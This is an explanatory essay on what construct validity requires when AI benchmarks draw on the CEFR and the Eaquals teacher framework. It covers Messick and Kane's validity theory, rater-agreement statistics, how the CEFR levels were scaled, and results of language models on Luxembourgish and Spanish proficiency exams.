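# Benchmarking AI systems against language-teaching standards such as the CEFR: what construct validity requires

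## The teaching standards and the meaning of construct validity

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that lets developers compare systems. Language education has long had detailed public descriptions of what competent people can do, and researchers now build benchmarks from them. Some of these benchmarks test whether a language model can use a language at a given level, or recognise that level in a learner's essay. Others test whether a model knows and does what a language teacher should. Both kinds require researchers to turn a description of human competence into a task and then a score, a process that testing specialists call operationalisation. The ability that the score is meant to measure is the construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so anyone who reports a score as "teaching ability" or "B2 English" needs to show why the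 score measures that ability. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support this interpretation. Psychologists developed the idea about seventy years ago for tests that people take.

### The CEFR and its levels

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose members include every European Union country, published the *Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* (CEFR) in 2001, after trial versions in 1996 and 1998. In 2020 it issued a Companion volume with a revised and larger set of descriptors. Almost all of the Council's member states use the framework as a reference tool. Its stated aims were to help educational institutions in different countries co-operate, to give them a basis for recognising one another's language qualifications, and to help learners, teachers, course designers and examining bodies co-ordinate their work. These aims served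 a political one, a Europe whose citizens use several languages.

The framework has six main levels. *The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR)*, a 2006 summary by framework co-author Brian North for Eaquals, an association of language-teaching institutions, groups them in three bands: A1 and A2 for the basic user, B1 and B2 for the independent user, and C1 and C2 for the proficient user. "Plus" levels such as B1+ mark strong performances that fall short of the next level, and the 2020 volume adds a Pre-A1 level at the bottom. Descriptors, short statements of what a learner at a given level can do, define the levels separately for dozens of activities and aspects of competence. One B2 descriptor begins, "Can take an active part in informal discussion in familiar contexts". For writing, the descriptors run from a postcard with holiday greetings at A1, through personal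 letters about experiences at B1, to complex reports and reviews of literary works at C2. A Swiss research project scaled the original descriptors statistically. The Council chose the "can do" wording because it wanted teachers to plan backwards from what learners need to do in life and to record what learners have achieved instead of what they lack.

The CEFR defines a broad construct. It replaces the four skills of listening, speaking, reading and writing with four modes of communication: reception, production, interaction and mediation. Mediation includes relaying a text to someone who cannot read it and helping a group reach an understanding. The framework treats the learner as a "social agent" who uses language to get something done with other people. A multiple-choice reading paper tests only a small part of this construct.

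The Council of Europe also describes the CEFR as a tool for educational reform and "not a standardisation tool". It says that no body monitors the framework's use and that the framework was never meant to justify a gate-keeping function for tests. The chapter on assessment in the 2001 edition does not mention test items. The Council has published separate manuals for linking examinations to the levels, but the framework itself contains no tasks, answer keys or pass marks. Any claim that a model has "reached C1" therefore depends on someone's choices about all three.

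### A framework for teachers

The CEFR describes learners and other users of a language. Other documents describe what language teachers should know and do. The most relevant here is the *Eaquals Framework for Language Teacher Training & Development*, which divides a language teacher's work into five main areas with 25 sub-sections. The association Eaquals (Evaluation and Accreditation of Quality in Language Services) wrote it mainly for teachers assessing themselves and for people who design or accredit training courses (Eaquals, 2016).

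| Main area | Sub-sections |
|---|---|
| Planning teaching and learning | Learner needs; curriculum and syllabus; lesson aims and outcomes; tasks, activities and materials |
| Teaching and supporting learning | Methodology; resources; interacting with learners; lesson management; digital media; monitoring learning; learner autonomy |
| Assessment of learning | Assessment and the curriculum; test types; impact of assessment on learning; assessment and learning processes |
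| Language, communication and culture | Using the target language with learners; applying the principles of the CEFR; giving sound language models and guidance; handling cultural issues; applying insights from linguistics |
| The teacher as professional | Self-assessment and autonomy; collaborative development; exploratory teaching; lesson observation; professional conduct |

Each sub-section lists knowledge and skills at three phases of development. Teachers in the first phase are "competent replicators" who follow good models with guidance. Those in the second are "aware practitioners", and those in the third are "expert facilitators" who can also guide colleagues. For instance, a first-phase teacher uses procedures designed by the school to determine what learners need, while a third-phase teacher designs such procedures for a range of contexts. The framework places values and attitudes,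 such as respect for learners' backgrounds and a belief in lifelong learning, ahead of all the descriptors. Eaquals expects that an experienced teacher may be in different phases for different skills.

Few people would confuse the two documents when assessing human candidates. A fluent speaker of English with no training may be unable to explain why a learner's sentence is wrong, or to guess which explanation a beginner could follow. The confusion is easier with language models because they produce fluent prose most readily, and a polished paragraph about the present perfect looks like teaching whether or not it would help anyone. A model's result in a CEFR examination is evidence about its use of the language, so claims about its teaching need tasks based on the document that describes teaching. Recognising that a learner's essay is at B1 is a third ability, which trained raters have and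 which would fall somewhere under assessment and the application of the CEFR in the Eaquals scheme.

Both documents were also written to describe people. Descriptors about lesson observation or working with colleagues apply to someone with a job and a career, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to hold the listed beliefs. The problem with the CEFR is subtler. An examiner who awards B2 after talking to a candidate for fifteen minutes relies on background knowledge about people, such as the fact that someone who can argue a point in a discussion can nearly always ask for directions too. Researchers would need to test whether abilities occur together in the same way in a language model, because giving the model a human level label does not show that they do.

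### Construct validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the modern idea of construct validity to psychologists in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Under older methods, psychologists validated a test by correlating it with an outcome of interest or by showing that its questions fairly sampled a defined body of material. The paper deals with cases in which no outcome or body of material is "entirely adequate to define the quality" being measured. In its main example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. That figure needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, investigators need more evidence to decide between that and other explanations, such as academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with acquaintances'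 ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observable facts its nomological network. This network gives the construct its meaning. Investigators test it by comparing groups that ought to differ, correlating measures that ought to agree, observing how scores change after an intervention and studying how candidates arrive at their answers. If "teaching ability" in a language model is such a construct, a model with a high score should also give explanations that experienced teachers prefer and learners benefit from, and a deliberately weakened version of it should score lower. When coaching raises a pupil's test score without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure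 of intellectual functioning. Likewise, if tuning a model on tasks resembling the benchmark's raises its score without improving its teaching, the benchmark is a poor measure of teaching ability.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, combined the older kinds of validity into one in a 1989 chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. In a shorter 1995 paper, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he insisted that validity is a property of what a score means and of the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. He distinguished six aspects of the evidence. The content aspect concerns whether the tasks are relevant and representative, the substantive aspect whether candidates use the processes that theory predicts, and the structural aspect whether the scoring matches the structure of the construct. The other three are generalisability across tasks, groups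 and settings, external relations with other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. Including consequences has remained contentious. Shepard (2016) keeps interpretation and use together, but regards the two-by-two table in Messick's 1989 chapter as a mistake because it encouraged people to separate things that are entwined.

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people", but Messick allowed scores to describe groups, situations, objects and institutions too, so his theory does not rule out an AI system as a test candidate. He also held that each time a score is used with a new population, evidence is needed to establish whether it keeps its meaning. Decades of data on how human candidates behave in a CEFR examination therefore do not automatically apply to a system that learned the language from a large part of the internet.

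### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick named two threats to construct validity and thought both were present in every assessment. One of them, construct under-representation, means that a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. A benchmark of "language teaching" that consists of questions about grammar terminology would badly under-represent its construct, because it would leave out four of the five Eaquals areas and most of the fifth.

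Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unconnected with the construct. It can lower scores, as when a history test is so wordy that poor readers fail questions they could have answered aloud. When this difficulty affects one group more than another, analysts look for differential item functioning, meaning that an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise scores. Messick's examples of this "irrelevant easiness" include a reading passage that some candidates already know well. The equivalent for a language model is an examination paper that was in its training data. A rater's preference for long answers also raises scores for reasons unconnected with the construct.

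Which variance counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the wider "mathematical power" that American curriculum standards aimed at. Similarly, clear prose is irrelevant to a test of what a model knows about grammar but central to a test of how well it explains grammar to learners. Benchmark designers need to specify which of these they are testing before they can decide what the score should exclude.

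### Kane's chain from performance to decision

Messick's framework is thorough, but it gives a test developer little help in deciding what to check first. Michael Kane took up this problem in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990), observing that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence much better than it explained which kinds a particular case required. He proposed writing out the intended interpretation as an argument, step by step, and then looking for evidence on each step. The mature version of his approach has four steps, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* labels scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

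In an invented example, a school is considering an AI teaching assistant to comment on the writing of adult learners at B1. A benchmark gives the assistant 50 emails written by learners. An LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' responses) marks each comment against a rubric, or list of criteria. The judge rates the assistant's comments as good enough on 42 emails, or 84%.

Scoring is the step from the comments to the figure of 84%. It is sound if the criteria capture what makes a comment good and the judge applies them as a competent teacher would. A judge that rewards length or courtesy, or accepts a confident correction of something that was not an error, makes the score invalid. *Validation of educational assessments* lists relevant evidence, including trials of items and scoring options and the selection and training of raters.

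Generalisation is the step from 84% on these emails to the expected result on all the similar tasks the benchmark might have contained. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* gives Kane's term for that larger set, the "universe of generalisation". With 50 emails, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%, even if the emails are a random sample. If they are all complaints to hotels by Spanish speakers, the figure may not hold for job applications by Vietnamese speakers, and adding more hotel complaints would not help.

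Extrapolation is the step from performance on benchmark tasks to performance in real use, which Kane calls the target domain. Unlike a real class, the benchmark had no learners who might ignore the comment, misread it or reply with a question, and no human teacher who remembered what the group had studied the week before. Evidence for this step could come from more realistic tasks or, better, from a study of whether learners whose assistants score higher on the benchmark write better afterwards.

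The last step, implications, leads to a decision. If the other three steps hold and the assistant actually comments adequately five times out of six, that may be good enough for drafts that a teacher corrects before learners see them. It is probably not good enough for comments that go straight to B1 learners, who are poorly placed to notice an inadequate one. Because the same score may justify one use and not another, Shepard wants validation research organised around particular uses.

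The steps form a chain, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for a gap in another. Narrower claims need less support. A developer who claims only that the assistant satisfied this judge on these 50 emails has very little to defend. Claiming that the assistant "can teach writing" requires evidence for the first three steps, and recommending it to schools requires evidence for all four.

### Agreement between raters

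Developers often support the scoring step by showing that two raters, or a human and an LLM judge, reach the same verdicts. The obvious statistic is the percentage of cases in which they agree, and it can mislead. Suppose that two raters judge 100 criteria as pass or fail:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: pass** | 88 | 4 |
| **Rater A: fail** | 4 | 4 |

They agree on 92 of 100. But each rater passes 92% of the criteria, and two raters who handed out passes at that rate without reading anything would both say "pass" 84.6% of the time (0.92 × 0.92) and both say "fail" 0.6% of the time (0.08 × 0.08). They would agree on about 85.3% by luck. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was available:

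κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is only 0.46 here, despite 92% raw agreement, because the raters agreed on just 4 of the 12 criteria that at least one of them failed. Had the verdicts been balanced, with 46 joint passes, 46 joint fails and the same 8 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. Capable models pass most criteria, so benchmark reports should be expected to have lopsided verdicts, and giving only raw agreement omits how well the raters agree on failures. Even a high kappa shows only that the raters are consistent, which they could be because they both like long answers.

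Kappa treats all disagreements alike, which suits pass/fail decisions but not six ordered levels. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so confusing A1 with C2 is penalised 25 times as heavily as confusing B1 with B2. Disagreements between adjacent levels therefore reduce QWK only slightly. If texts are spread evenly over the six CEFR levels and one rater swaps the two levels within every band, calling each A1 text A2 and each A2 text A1, and likewise for B and C, QWK is still 0.83 even though the two raters never agree.

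Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the items at random. For the 100 criteria above, it also comes to 0.46. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a panel of teachers who each mark only some of the responses.

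## How the CEFR levels and the teacher descriptors were made

A "B1" label on a benchmark task can be no better supported than the B1 level itself. Most of the evidence for the CEFR levels comes from two surveys of teachers in Switzerland, which Günther Schneider of the University of Fribourg and Brian North ran in 1994 and 1995.

North's chapter in *Studies in Language Testing volume 27* traces the CEFR's C2 level back to the Cambridge Proficiency examination of 1913 and B2 to Cambridge's First Certificate of 1939. B1 began in the 1970s as the Threshold Level, a Council of Europe specification of the language an immigrant needed to integrate into society. By the 1990s examining boards had a rough shared sense of these stages, but little evidence about which abilities belonged at which stage. North (1996) pointed out in *Description and Assessment of Foreign Language Learning Proficiency*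 that a single author or a small committee had written almost every existing scale by intuition. Training raters does not fix a descriptor that the author put at the wrong level, because the raters all learn to apply the same mistake. North adopted the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1928 requirement that the opinions of the people who build a scale should not affect the values of its statements.

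### Collecting and sorting descriptors

North and Schneider started from more than 30 existing scales. They split the level descriptions into single statements, removed repetitions and negative wordings, and wrote about 80 new descriptors for communication strategies, which the older scales hardly covered. This gave them a pool of roughly 1,000 descriptors in each of the two years.

The researchers took the pool of descriptors to 32 workshops, with about 250 teachers in total. Teachers watched videos of two learners talking and argued about which was better, so that the researchers could check that the pool covered what teachers look for. Pairs of teachers also sorted 60 to 90 descriptors into envelopes labelled with categories such as "Fluency" and "Coherence", and put any they found unclear or unhelpful in a spare envelope. In later workshops, pairs sorted the remaining descriptors into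 low, middle and high levels, and then into six levels where they could. The researchers dropped descriptors that different pairs placed differently. According to the Council of Europe, teachers also tended to reject or split descriptors longer than about 25 words.

### From ratings to a scale

The best descriptors went into questionnaires of 50 items each, aimed at different levels. At the end of the school year, each teacher used one to rate about ten of their learners. A rating of 0 meant the task described was beyond the learner, 1 that the learner could do it in favourable circumstances, 2 in normal circumstances without support, 3 even in difficult circumstances, and 4 that the learner could clearly do better.

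Schneider and North (2000), in *Dans d'autres langues, je suis capable de*, report that about 100 teachers and 1,000 learners took part in 1994, all in English classes. In 1995, when they added French and German, 190 teachers and 1,700 learners took part. The Council of Europe gives slightly different totals of almost 300 teachers and some 2,800 learners, in about 500 classes. The learners came from lower and upper secondary schools, vocational schools and adult education.

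No questionnaire contained every descriptor, so questionnaires for neighbouring levels shared some descriptors. Some teachers are also stricter than others, so the researchers had all of them rate video recordings of learners, in addition to their own classes, to measure how strict each teacher was.

To put everything on one scale, the researchers used the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In its simplest form, for yes/no judgements, it gives the probability that a learner of proficiency θ can do what a descriptor of difficulty δ describes:

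P(yes) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Both quantities are in units called logits, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. When θ and δ are equal, the probability is 0.50. For a learner at 0.72 logits, the lower edge of B2 on North's scale, and a descriptor at −1.23, the lower edge of B1, the difference is 1.95 and the probability is about 0.88. For the same learner and a descriptor at 2.80, the lower edge of C1, the difference is −2.08 and the probability is about 0.11.

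The Swiss data had five ratings instead of two, and teachers of varying strictness, so the analysis needed a longer formula:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − γ − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of rating k, γ is the teacher's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of getting from rating k − 1 to rating k. In the yes/no version, a teacher half a logit stricter than average would lower the probability in the example from 0.88 to 0.81. The software estimates all these values together by finding the set that best fits the ratings.

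The model makes the strong assumption that the order of difficulty of the descriptors is the same for all learners, although more proficient learners are more likely to meet every descriptor. The researchers removed descriptors from the analysis if their ratings departed too far from this pattern, so the final scale is tidy partly because of this selection.

The finished scale had 294 descriptors. The easiest, at −5.68 logits, covered basic greetings and words such as "yes" and "please", and the hardest, at 4.68, a good command of idioms and their connotations. Such a scale has no natural breaks, and North acknowledged that setting cut-offs is always a subjective decision. He and Schneider marked off units of about equal size, looked for jumps in content, and compared the result with existing examinations and the Threshold specification. They ended up with ten bands, including a "Tourist"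 band below A1:

| | Tourist | A1 | A2 | A2+ | B1 | B1+ | B2 | B2+ | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower edge (logits)** | −5.39 | −4.29 | −3.23 | −2.21 | −1.23 | −0.26 | 0.72 | 1.74 | 2.80 | 3.90 |

The six levels of the CEFR come from merging the plus bands into the levels below them and leaving out "Tourist". Schneider and North call the number six a postulate and justify it on political and historical grounds. The resulting levels are unequal in size. The step from the bottom of B1 to the bottom of B2 is 1.95 logits, but the step from C1 to C2 is only 1.10. Quadratic weighted kappa, which benchmark developers often use for CEFR labels, treats the two steps as equal.

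### What the ratings established

The descriptors' order of difficulty stayed much the same when they were tested again. The researchers analysed the 1995 ratings of 108 listening and speaking descriptors twice, once on their own and once with 62 descriptors fixed at their 1994 values. The two sets of difficulty values correlated at 0.992, even though most of the 1995 teachers taught French or German and worked from translations. This figure is slightly inflated, because North had already removed eight of the 70 descriptors shared between the years for being unstable. Later projects also found high correlations with the original values. Self-assessment statements from ALTE, an association of European examining bodies, correlated at 0.97, and a self-assessment form for university entrants in Basel at 0.90. A study of 304 people in Finland for DIALANG, an online diagnostic test, found a correlation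 of 0.83, or 0.90 without one anomalous statement.

Language teachers in Switzerland agreed closely about which descriptors are harder for learners. Schneider and North similarly describe the scale as a consensus among the country's teachers.

The correlation between learners' self-ratings and their teachers' ratings was only 0.39 for the 208 learners who could be compared. North regarded this result as provisional, partly because of technical problems with the self-assessment data, and remarked that it did not show whether the learners or the teachers were right. Many teachers had also exaggerated the differences between learners in their classes, apparently using the ratings to rank them against each other. This had little effect on the order of the descriptors but made it hard to say what level a given learner had reached.

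The evidence is also thinner for some parts of the CEFR than for others, including several that text-only benchmarks depend on. Writing was not a major focus of the surveys, and the researchers adapted most of the descriptors for written production from those for speech. They discarded teachers' ratings for reports, essays and formal letters, probably because teachers were guessing about things they had not seen their learners do. Reading turned out to be a separate dimension, so they scaled it separately and linked it to the main scale afterwards. They had to drop descriptors of sociocultural competence altogether. Only six C2 descriptors received values, and North says the authors drafted most of the others intuitively. The Council of Europe points out that DIALANG and ALTE later found fairly stable values for reading and writing descriptors, which is some reassurance. But a claim that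 a language model "writes at C2" combines a skill the surveys barely covered with the level for which they had the least data.

The surveys also did not show that learners acquire a language in the order of the scale. That would require following the same learners over several years, whereas the Swiss teachers assessed their learners as they were at the end of one year. Teachers may consider a task hard partly because their course books introduce it late. North himself wrote in 1996 that the validity of the scale, when people used it as a scale, had yet to be established.

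### The critics and the replies

Glenn Fulcher, a language-testing researcher at the University of Leicester, has pressed this point hardest. In *The reification of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR)* (2010), he objects that the researchers scaled teachers' intuitive judgements rather than samples of what learners said or wrote. He calls the results "Frankenstein scales" because the descriptors came from many different testing systems and only their statistical behaviour holds them together. He argues that descriptors can form a single statistical dimension without corresponding to a single psychological ability or a single path of development, and that the notion of learners "climbing the CEFR ladder" is therefore naive. His larger complaint is that governments treat the levels as real objects and then require people to reach them, including outside Europe in places such as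 Hong Kong and Taiwan.

Fulcher cites Jan Hulstijn for the claim that the scales have no basis in theory or in research on second-language acquisition. The subtitle of Hulstijn's 2007 article *The Shaky Ground Beneath the CEFR* distinguishes quantitative from qualitative dimensions of proficiency, roughly how much a learner can do and how well. One can improve without the other. For example, a waiter may handle a narrow range of conversations almost perfectly, while a newly arrived engineer may get through nearly any conversation but make many mistakes.

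Fulcher says that North and Schneider admitted in 1998 that the scales lacked a theoretical basis. North argues that they have an empirical one. In slides for the Council of Europe in 2023, he answered the charge that the descriptors are not "scientifically-based" by pointing to three phases of research informed by latent trait theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a committee made the levels up, but it does not answer Fulcher's and Hulstijn's objections about acquisition, because the levels are still based on teachers' judgements, however well those judgements are scaled.

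Critics also object that the descriptors specify too little. Fulcher gives the example of the scale for transactions such as shopping, where travel agents appear only at B1. At A2, learners can both ask for and provide everyday goods and services, which, read literally, implies that they could work as shopkeepers. The scale also omits conditions such as the time allowed or the help available. Cyril Weir, another language tester, had complained in 2005 that the scales took too little account of how such conditions make the same "can do" task easier or harder.

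Charles Alderson and colleagues found similar problems in the Dutch CEFR Construct Project, when they tried to develop specifications for reading and listening tests. The descriptors used verbs such as "find" and "locate" without making clear whether they meant different things. Some features appeared at one level but were missing at the next. Nobody had defined words like "simple", and the descriptors contained almost nothing about test tasks.

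North replies to these complaints in his chapter. The Swiss team had chosen to describe what is new at each level instead of repeating the same features with "some" changed to "many", and they were reluctant to tidy up empirical results by hand. Some descriptors written for B2 came out at B1, which left gaps. North sets out a steady progression for listening in conversation, from slow, carefully articulated speech at A1 to animated talk between native speakers at B2+. He thinks it unwise to use one definition of "simple" for all languages and groups of learners. His main point is that the scales describe the learner, not the task, and that the authors never meant them as test specifications. Green responds to Fulcher's political complaint in *Requirements for Reference Level Descriptions for English*, saying that imposing uniformity is not the framework's purpose and that its publications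 present it as a resource for people to consult.

These defences of the CEFR are fair, but benchmark developers still have to choose the tasks and pass marks, and citing the Swiss study does not show that those choices correspond to B1.

### The Companion volume

The Council of Europe developed the Companion volume between 2014 and 2019, publishing a preliminary version online in 2018 and the final one in 2020. For the existing scales, the team drew on descriptors that other projects had calibrated to the CEFR levels since 2001. It wrote the scales for mediation, which the 2001 edition lacked, from scratch. North and Coreen Docherty described their validation in Cambridge English's *Research Notes* (2016). The procedure resembled the Swiss one. Participants matched descriptors to categories, then to levels, and finally judged whether they or someone they knew could do what each one described.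 The new scale values therefore still come from people's judgements about what people can do.

The revision also replaced the term "native speaker" with "proficient speaker". According to the Council of Europe's *A Guide to Action-oriented, Plurilingual and Intercultural Education* (2023), the CEFR never set native speakers as the goal, and the old term had occurred only 13 times in the descriptors, always in connection with whether a native speaker adjusted to the learner. Under one B2 descriptor, for example, learners might struggle in a discussion among several native speakers who did not modify their language. The change seems sensible, since many people speak a language very well without having grown up with it. But the Swiss teachers rated their learners against the old wording, so if an edited descriptor stays at its level, the evidence for that level is, strictly, about a slightly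 different sentence.

The team also replaced the scale for phonology. Phonology had been the only category in which descriptors worked significantly differently for English, French and German, and North had already kept it out of the CEFR's summary grid for assessing speech.

### The teacher descriptors

The Eaquals Framework for teachers came out of an internal Eaquals project involving specialists from several countries. Eaquals presents it as a complement to the European Profiling Grid (EPG), a less detailed description of language teachers' competences. Eaquals mentions no difficulty values or survey like the Swiss one in its description of the framework, and it does not claim any for the Grid. This may not matter much for self-assessment and course design. A teacher deciding what to work on next needs clear, relevant descriptors, which experienced specialists are well placed to write.

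It matters more if someone uses the three phases as a measuring scale, as a benchmark would if it treated a third-phase task as harder than a first-phase one. A study modelled on the Swiss one could test whether the phases form such a scale. Managers who observe lessons would rate teachers they know on a few dozen descriptors. They would also all rate the same videos of lessons, so that the researchers could adjust for how severely each manager rates. The phases might not form a single scale, because Eaquals expects experienced teachers to be in different phases for different skills.

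Some of the phases also seem to reflect responsibility as much as difficulty. People are usually given third-phase work, such as designing a school's needs analysis, only after years of carrying out such analyses. A language model can draft a needs-analysis questionnaire in seconds, but may find it much harder to work out what a particular class of adults needs on a given evening. This is a concern for L2-Bench, a benchmark that draws on European teaching frameworks.

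### Human difficulty and model difficulty

The same problem affects the CEFR, despite its better evidence. The Council of Europe explains that Rasch values remain constant for new groups if those groups belong to "the same statistical population" as the original one. That condition was hard to meet even among the Swiss learners. Their teachers judged that adult beginners found "real life" tasks significantly easier than 14-year-olds did, which is differential item functioning between two groups in the same country. A language model, which learned from text and has never done such tasks in daily life, differs from the original learners much more than the adults differed from the teenagers.

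The CEFR scales describe only what is new at each level, so their users assume that a learner at a higher level also has the abilities described at lower levels, as Berger (2016) explains for scales of this kind. This assumption is a simplification even for human learners. North (2020) stresses in *The CEFR renewed* that no two learners are at A2 for exactly the same reasons.

An invented example shows how badly the assumption could fail for an AI system. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of tasks at the lower edge of C1, or 2.80 logits. Under the Rasch formula, its proficiency is 2.80 + ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 5.74, and it should fail roughly one in 8,000 tasks at the lower edge of A2. If it actually fails four in ten of them, perhaps because they involve quick spoken exchanges in a noisy shop, no single value of θ describes its proficiency. Calling the system "C1" would be misleading,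 and so would averaging the two results and calling it "B1".

Researchers can test whether tasks fall in the same order of difficulty for models as for learners. They would give both groups the same tasks, estimate the difficulty of each task separately for each group, and compare the orders. The models would have to be reasonably varied, since twenty versions of one system provide much less information than twenty learners. Where the orders agree, the human levels may be a usable guide to which tasks are hard for models. Where they disagree, the benchmark needs to report results task by task, because success on the C1 tasks would be weak evidence of success on the A2 ones.

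## Language models taking CEFR examinations

The most direct way to compare a language model with the CEFR is to give it an examination written for learners. Lothritz and Cabot (2025), in *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, did this with 45 models in Luxembourgish, a language with about 600,000 speakers and few tests designed for AI systems. They asked how well the models would do and whether the scores would predict performance on other tasks. Their results also give some idea of whether tasks that are harder for learners are also harder for models.

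### The Luxembourgish exams

The exams came from the Institut National des Langues Luxembourg (INLL), which sets one for each level from A1 to C2. Together they contain 630 questions, a little over 100 per level, divided almost evenly among vocabulary, grammar, reading and listening.

One of the researchers, who speaks Luxembourgish at a native level, converted the open gap-fill questions to multiple choice. In a typical question, the model chooses one of four prepositions to complete a sentence about a director who is proud of "our" performance. For the listening questions, the models received transcripts instead of recordings, which made this part a second reading test. The models did not have to speak or write anything beyond the chosen option, so of the CEFR's four modes of communication, the exams covered only reception, and only of written text.

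Every model received the same instruction to output only the best option. The researchers corrected small typos in the answers, but counted an answer as invalid if it was ambiguous or too different from all the options.

### The scores

The largest models did well, and most of the others did badly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 45 models and for GPT-5, which Valline, Lothritz and colleagues later tested on the same exams (*LuxIT*, 2025).

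| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.3 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 92.3 | 83.7 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 72.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 84.8 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 58.7 | 47.1 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 21.2 | 12.5 | 33.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
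| GPT-5 | 94.2 | 92.3 | 78.6 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 64.4 |

The newest model in the table, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models know Luxembourgish. They are more useful as evidence about the exams.

Lothritz and Cabot did not set a pass mark. GPT-5 passes all six exams if the mark is 60%, but at 80% it fails B1 while passing A1, A2, B2 and C1, which would be very odd for a human candidate. With about 100 questions per exam, the margin of error is roughly eight points, so GPT-5's result alone could be chance. But most of the models in the earlier study also scored higher at B2 than at B1. The difference is largest in reading, where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 42% of the B1 questions correctly and 81% of the B2 questions. Lothritz and Cabot say the reason is unclear.

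DeepSeek-R1 answered all 26 C2 grammar questions correctly but only 17 of the 26 at A2, so its C2 grammar score would have been a poor predictor of its A2 score.

Some of the low scores probably have little to do with Luxembourgish. Gemma 2 scored 40% at B1, 0% at B2 and 37% at C1, a pattern that would suggest an administrative error if a human candidate produced it. The 15 models with between 15 and 200 billion parameters mostly scored below chance, and lower than many smaller models. A mid-sized version of DeepSeek-R1 answered only one of the 155 reading questions correctly, although about half of all the comprehension questions were true/false, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who knew no Luxembourgish would score higher than that by guessing. A likelier explanation is that these models failed to give their answers in a form that the researchers could accept. That is construct-irrelevant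 variance, and it was large enough to reverse the ranking of small and mid-sized models.

### Published exams and memorised answers

A model may also score too high because its training data included the exam. This is a serious worry for the many exams whose past papers and practice versions are online, but less so for the Luxembourgish study, because INLL does not make its exams public.

Mayor-Rocher, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Tests of Spanish as a Foreign Language*, tested eight models on TELEIA, a benchmark of 100 new multiple-choice questions in the style of three existing exams. Of these, 36 test reading and follow SIELE, a Spanish proficiency certificate. Another 30 test grammar and follow an online placement test from the Instituto Cervantes, the Spanish government's language institute. The remaining 34 test word formation and meaning and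 follow a university entrance exam. According to *La Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a ranking of models in Spanish and related languages, experts in Spanish wrote and revised the questions.

The researchers also gave the models the original exams, to check that the new questions were comparable. This provides a rough test of memorisation, since a model that had memorised the originals should do better on them than on the new versions. Across eight models and three exams, the score on the original was higher in only six of 24 comparisons. This is mildly reassuring, but if the new questions are easier, that could hide an advantage from memorisation. To rule this out, researchers would need to give both versions to human learners who had seen neither. Newer models may also have trained on TELEIA's own questions, which have been online since 2024.

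The best model in the study, GPT-4, scored 97% on reading but only 80% on grammar and 79% on word formation and meaning. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues concluded that no model reached C1 or C2, at least on this type of grammar test. Thirty grammar questions are a weak basis for any claim about CEFR levels. The study also left out SIELE's listening, writing and speaking sections. Its scores became outdated quickly, since Meta's Llama 2 got 56% on the reading section and Llama 3.1 got 100%.

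Many of the models' grammar mistakes were ones that English-speaking learners of Spanish also make, such as using the indicative where Spanish requires the subjunctive. This is some evidence that exams for learners detect real weaknesses in models. In reading, however, six of the eight models answered that there were few mosquitoes at a work site, when the text says they are everywhere. The wrong option repeated a six-word phrase from the text, and the researchers think the models were matching the words. Human candidates do this too, and test writers include such options to catch them. But if matching phrases usually leads to the right answer, a model can earn a good reading score without understanding much of the text.

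### From a C1 exam to C1 proficiency

Examiners can infer C1 proficiency from a few tasks because human candidates who succeed on them usually have many other abilities that the tasks don't test. Someone who can choose the right ending for a rare adjective, for example, has usually spent years in classes or among speakers, and has also learned to greet people, ask for help and follow directions.

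The inference sometimes fails for people as well. Some scholars read a language fluently but can barely speak it, and some children of immigrants chat easily with their grandparents in a language but cannot read a newspaper in it. This is partly why full proficiency exams test speaking, writing, listening and reading separately.

Language models learn very differently from people, mostly from text, so there is less reason to expect the human pattern in them. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and the B1 reading questions suggest that it does not hold fully even within these exams. In *Do Large Language Models Grasp the Grammar?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found another case in Luxembourgish, where models' skill at translation correlated only weakly with their understanding of grammar, which would surprise a teacher who saw it in a class of learners.

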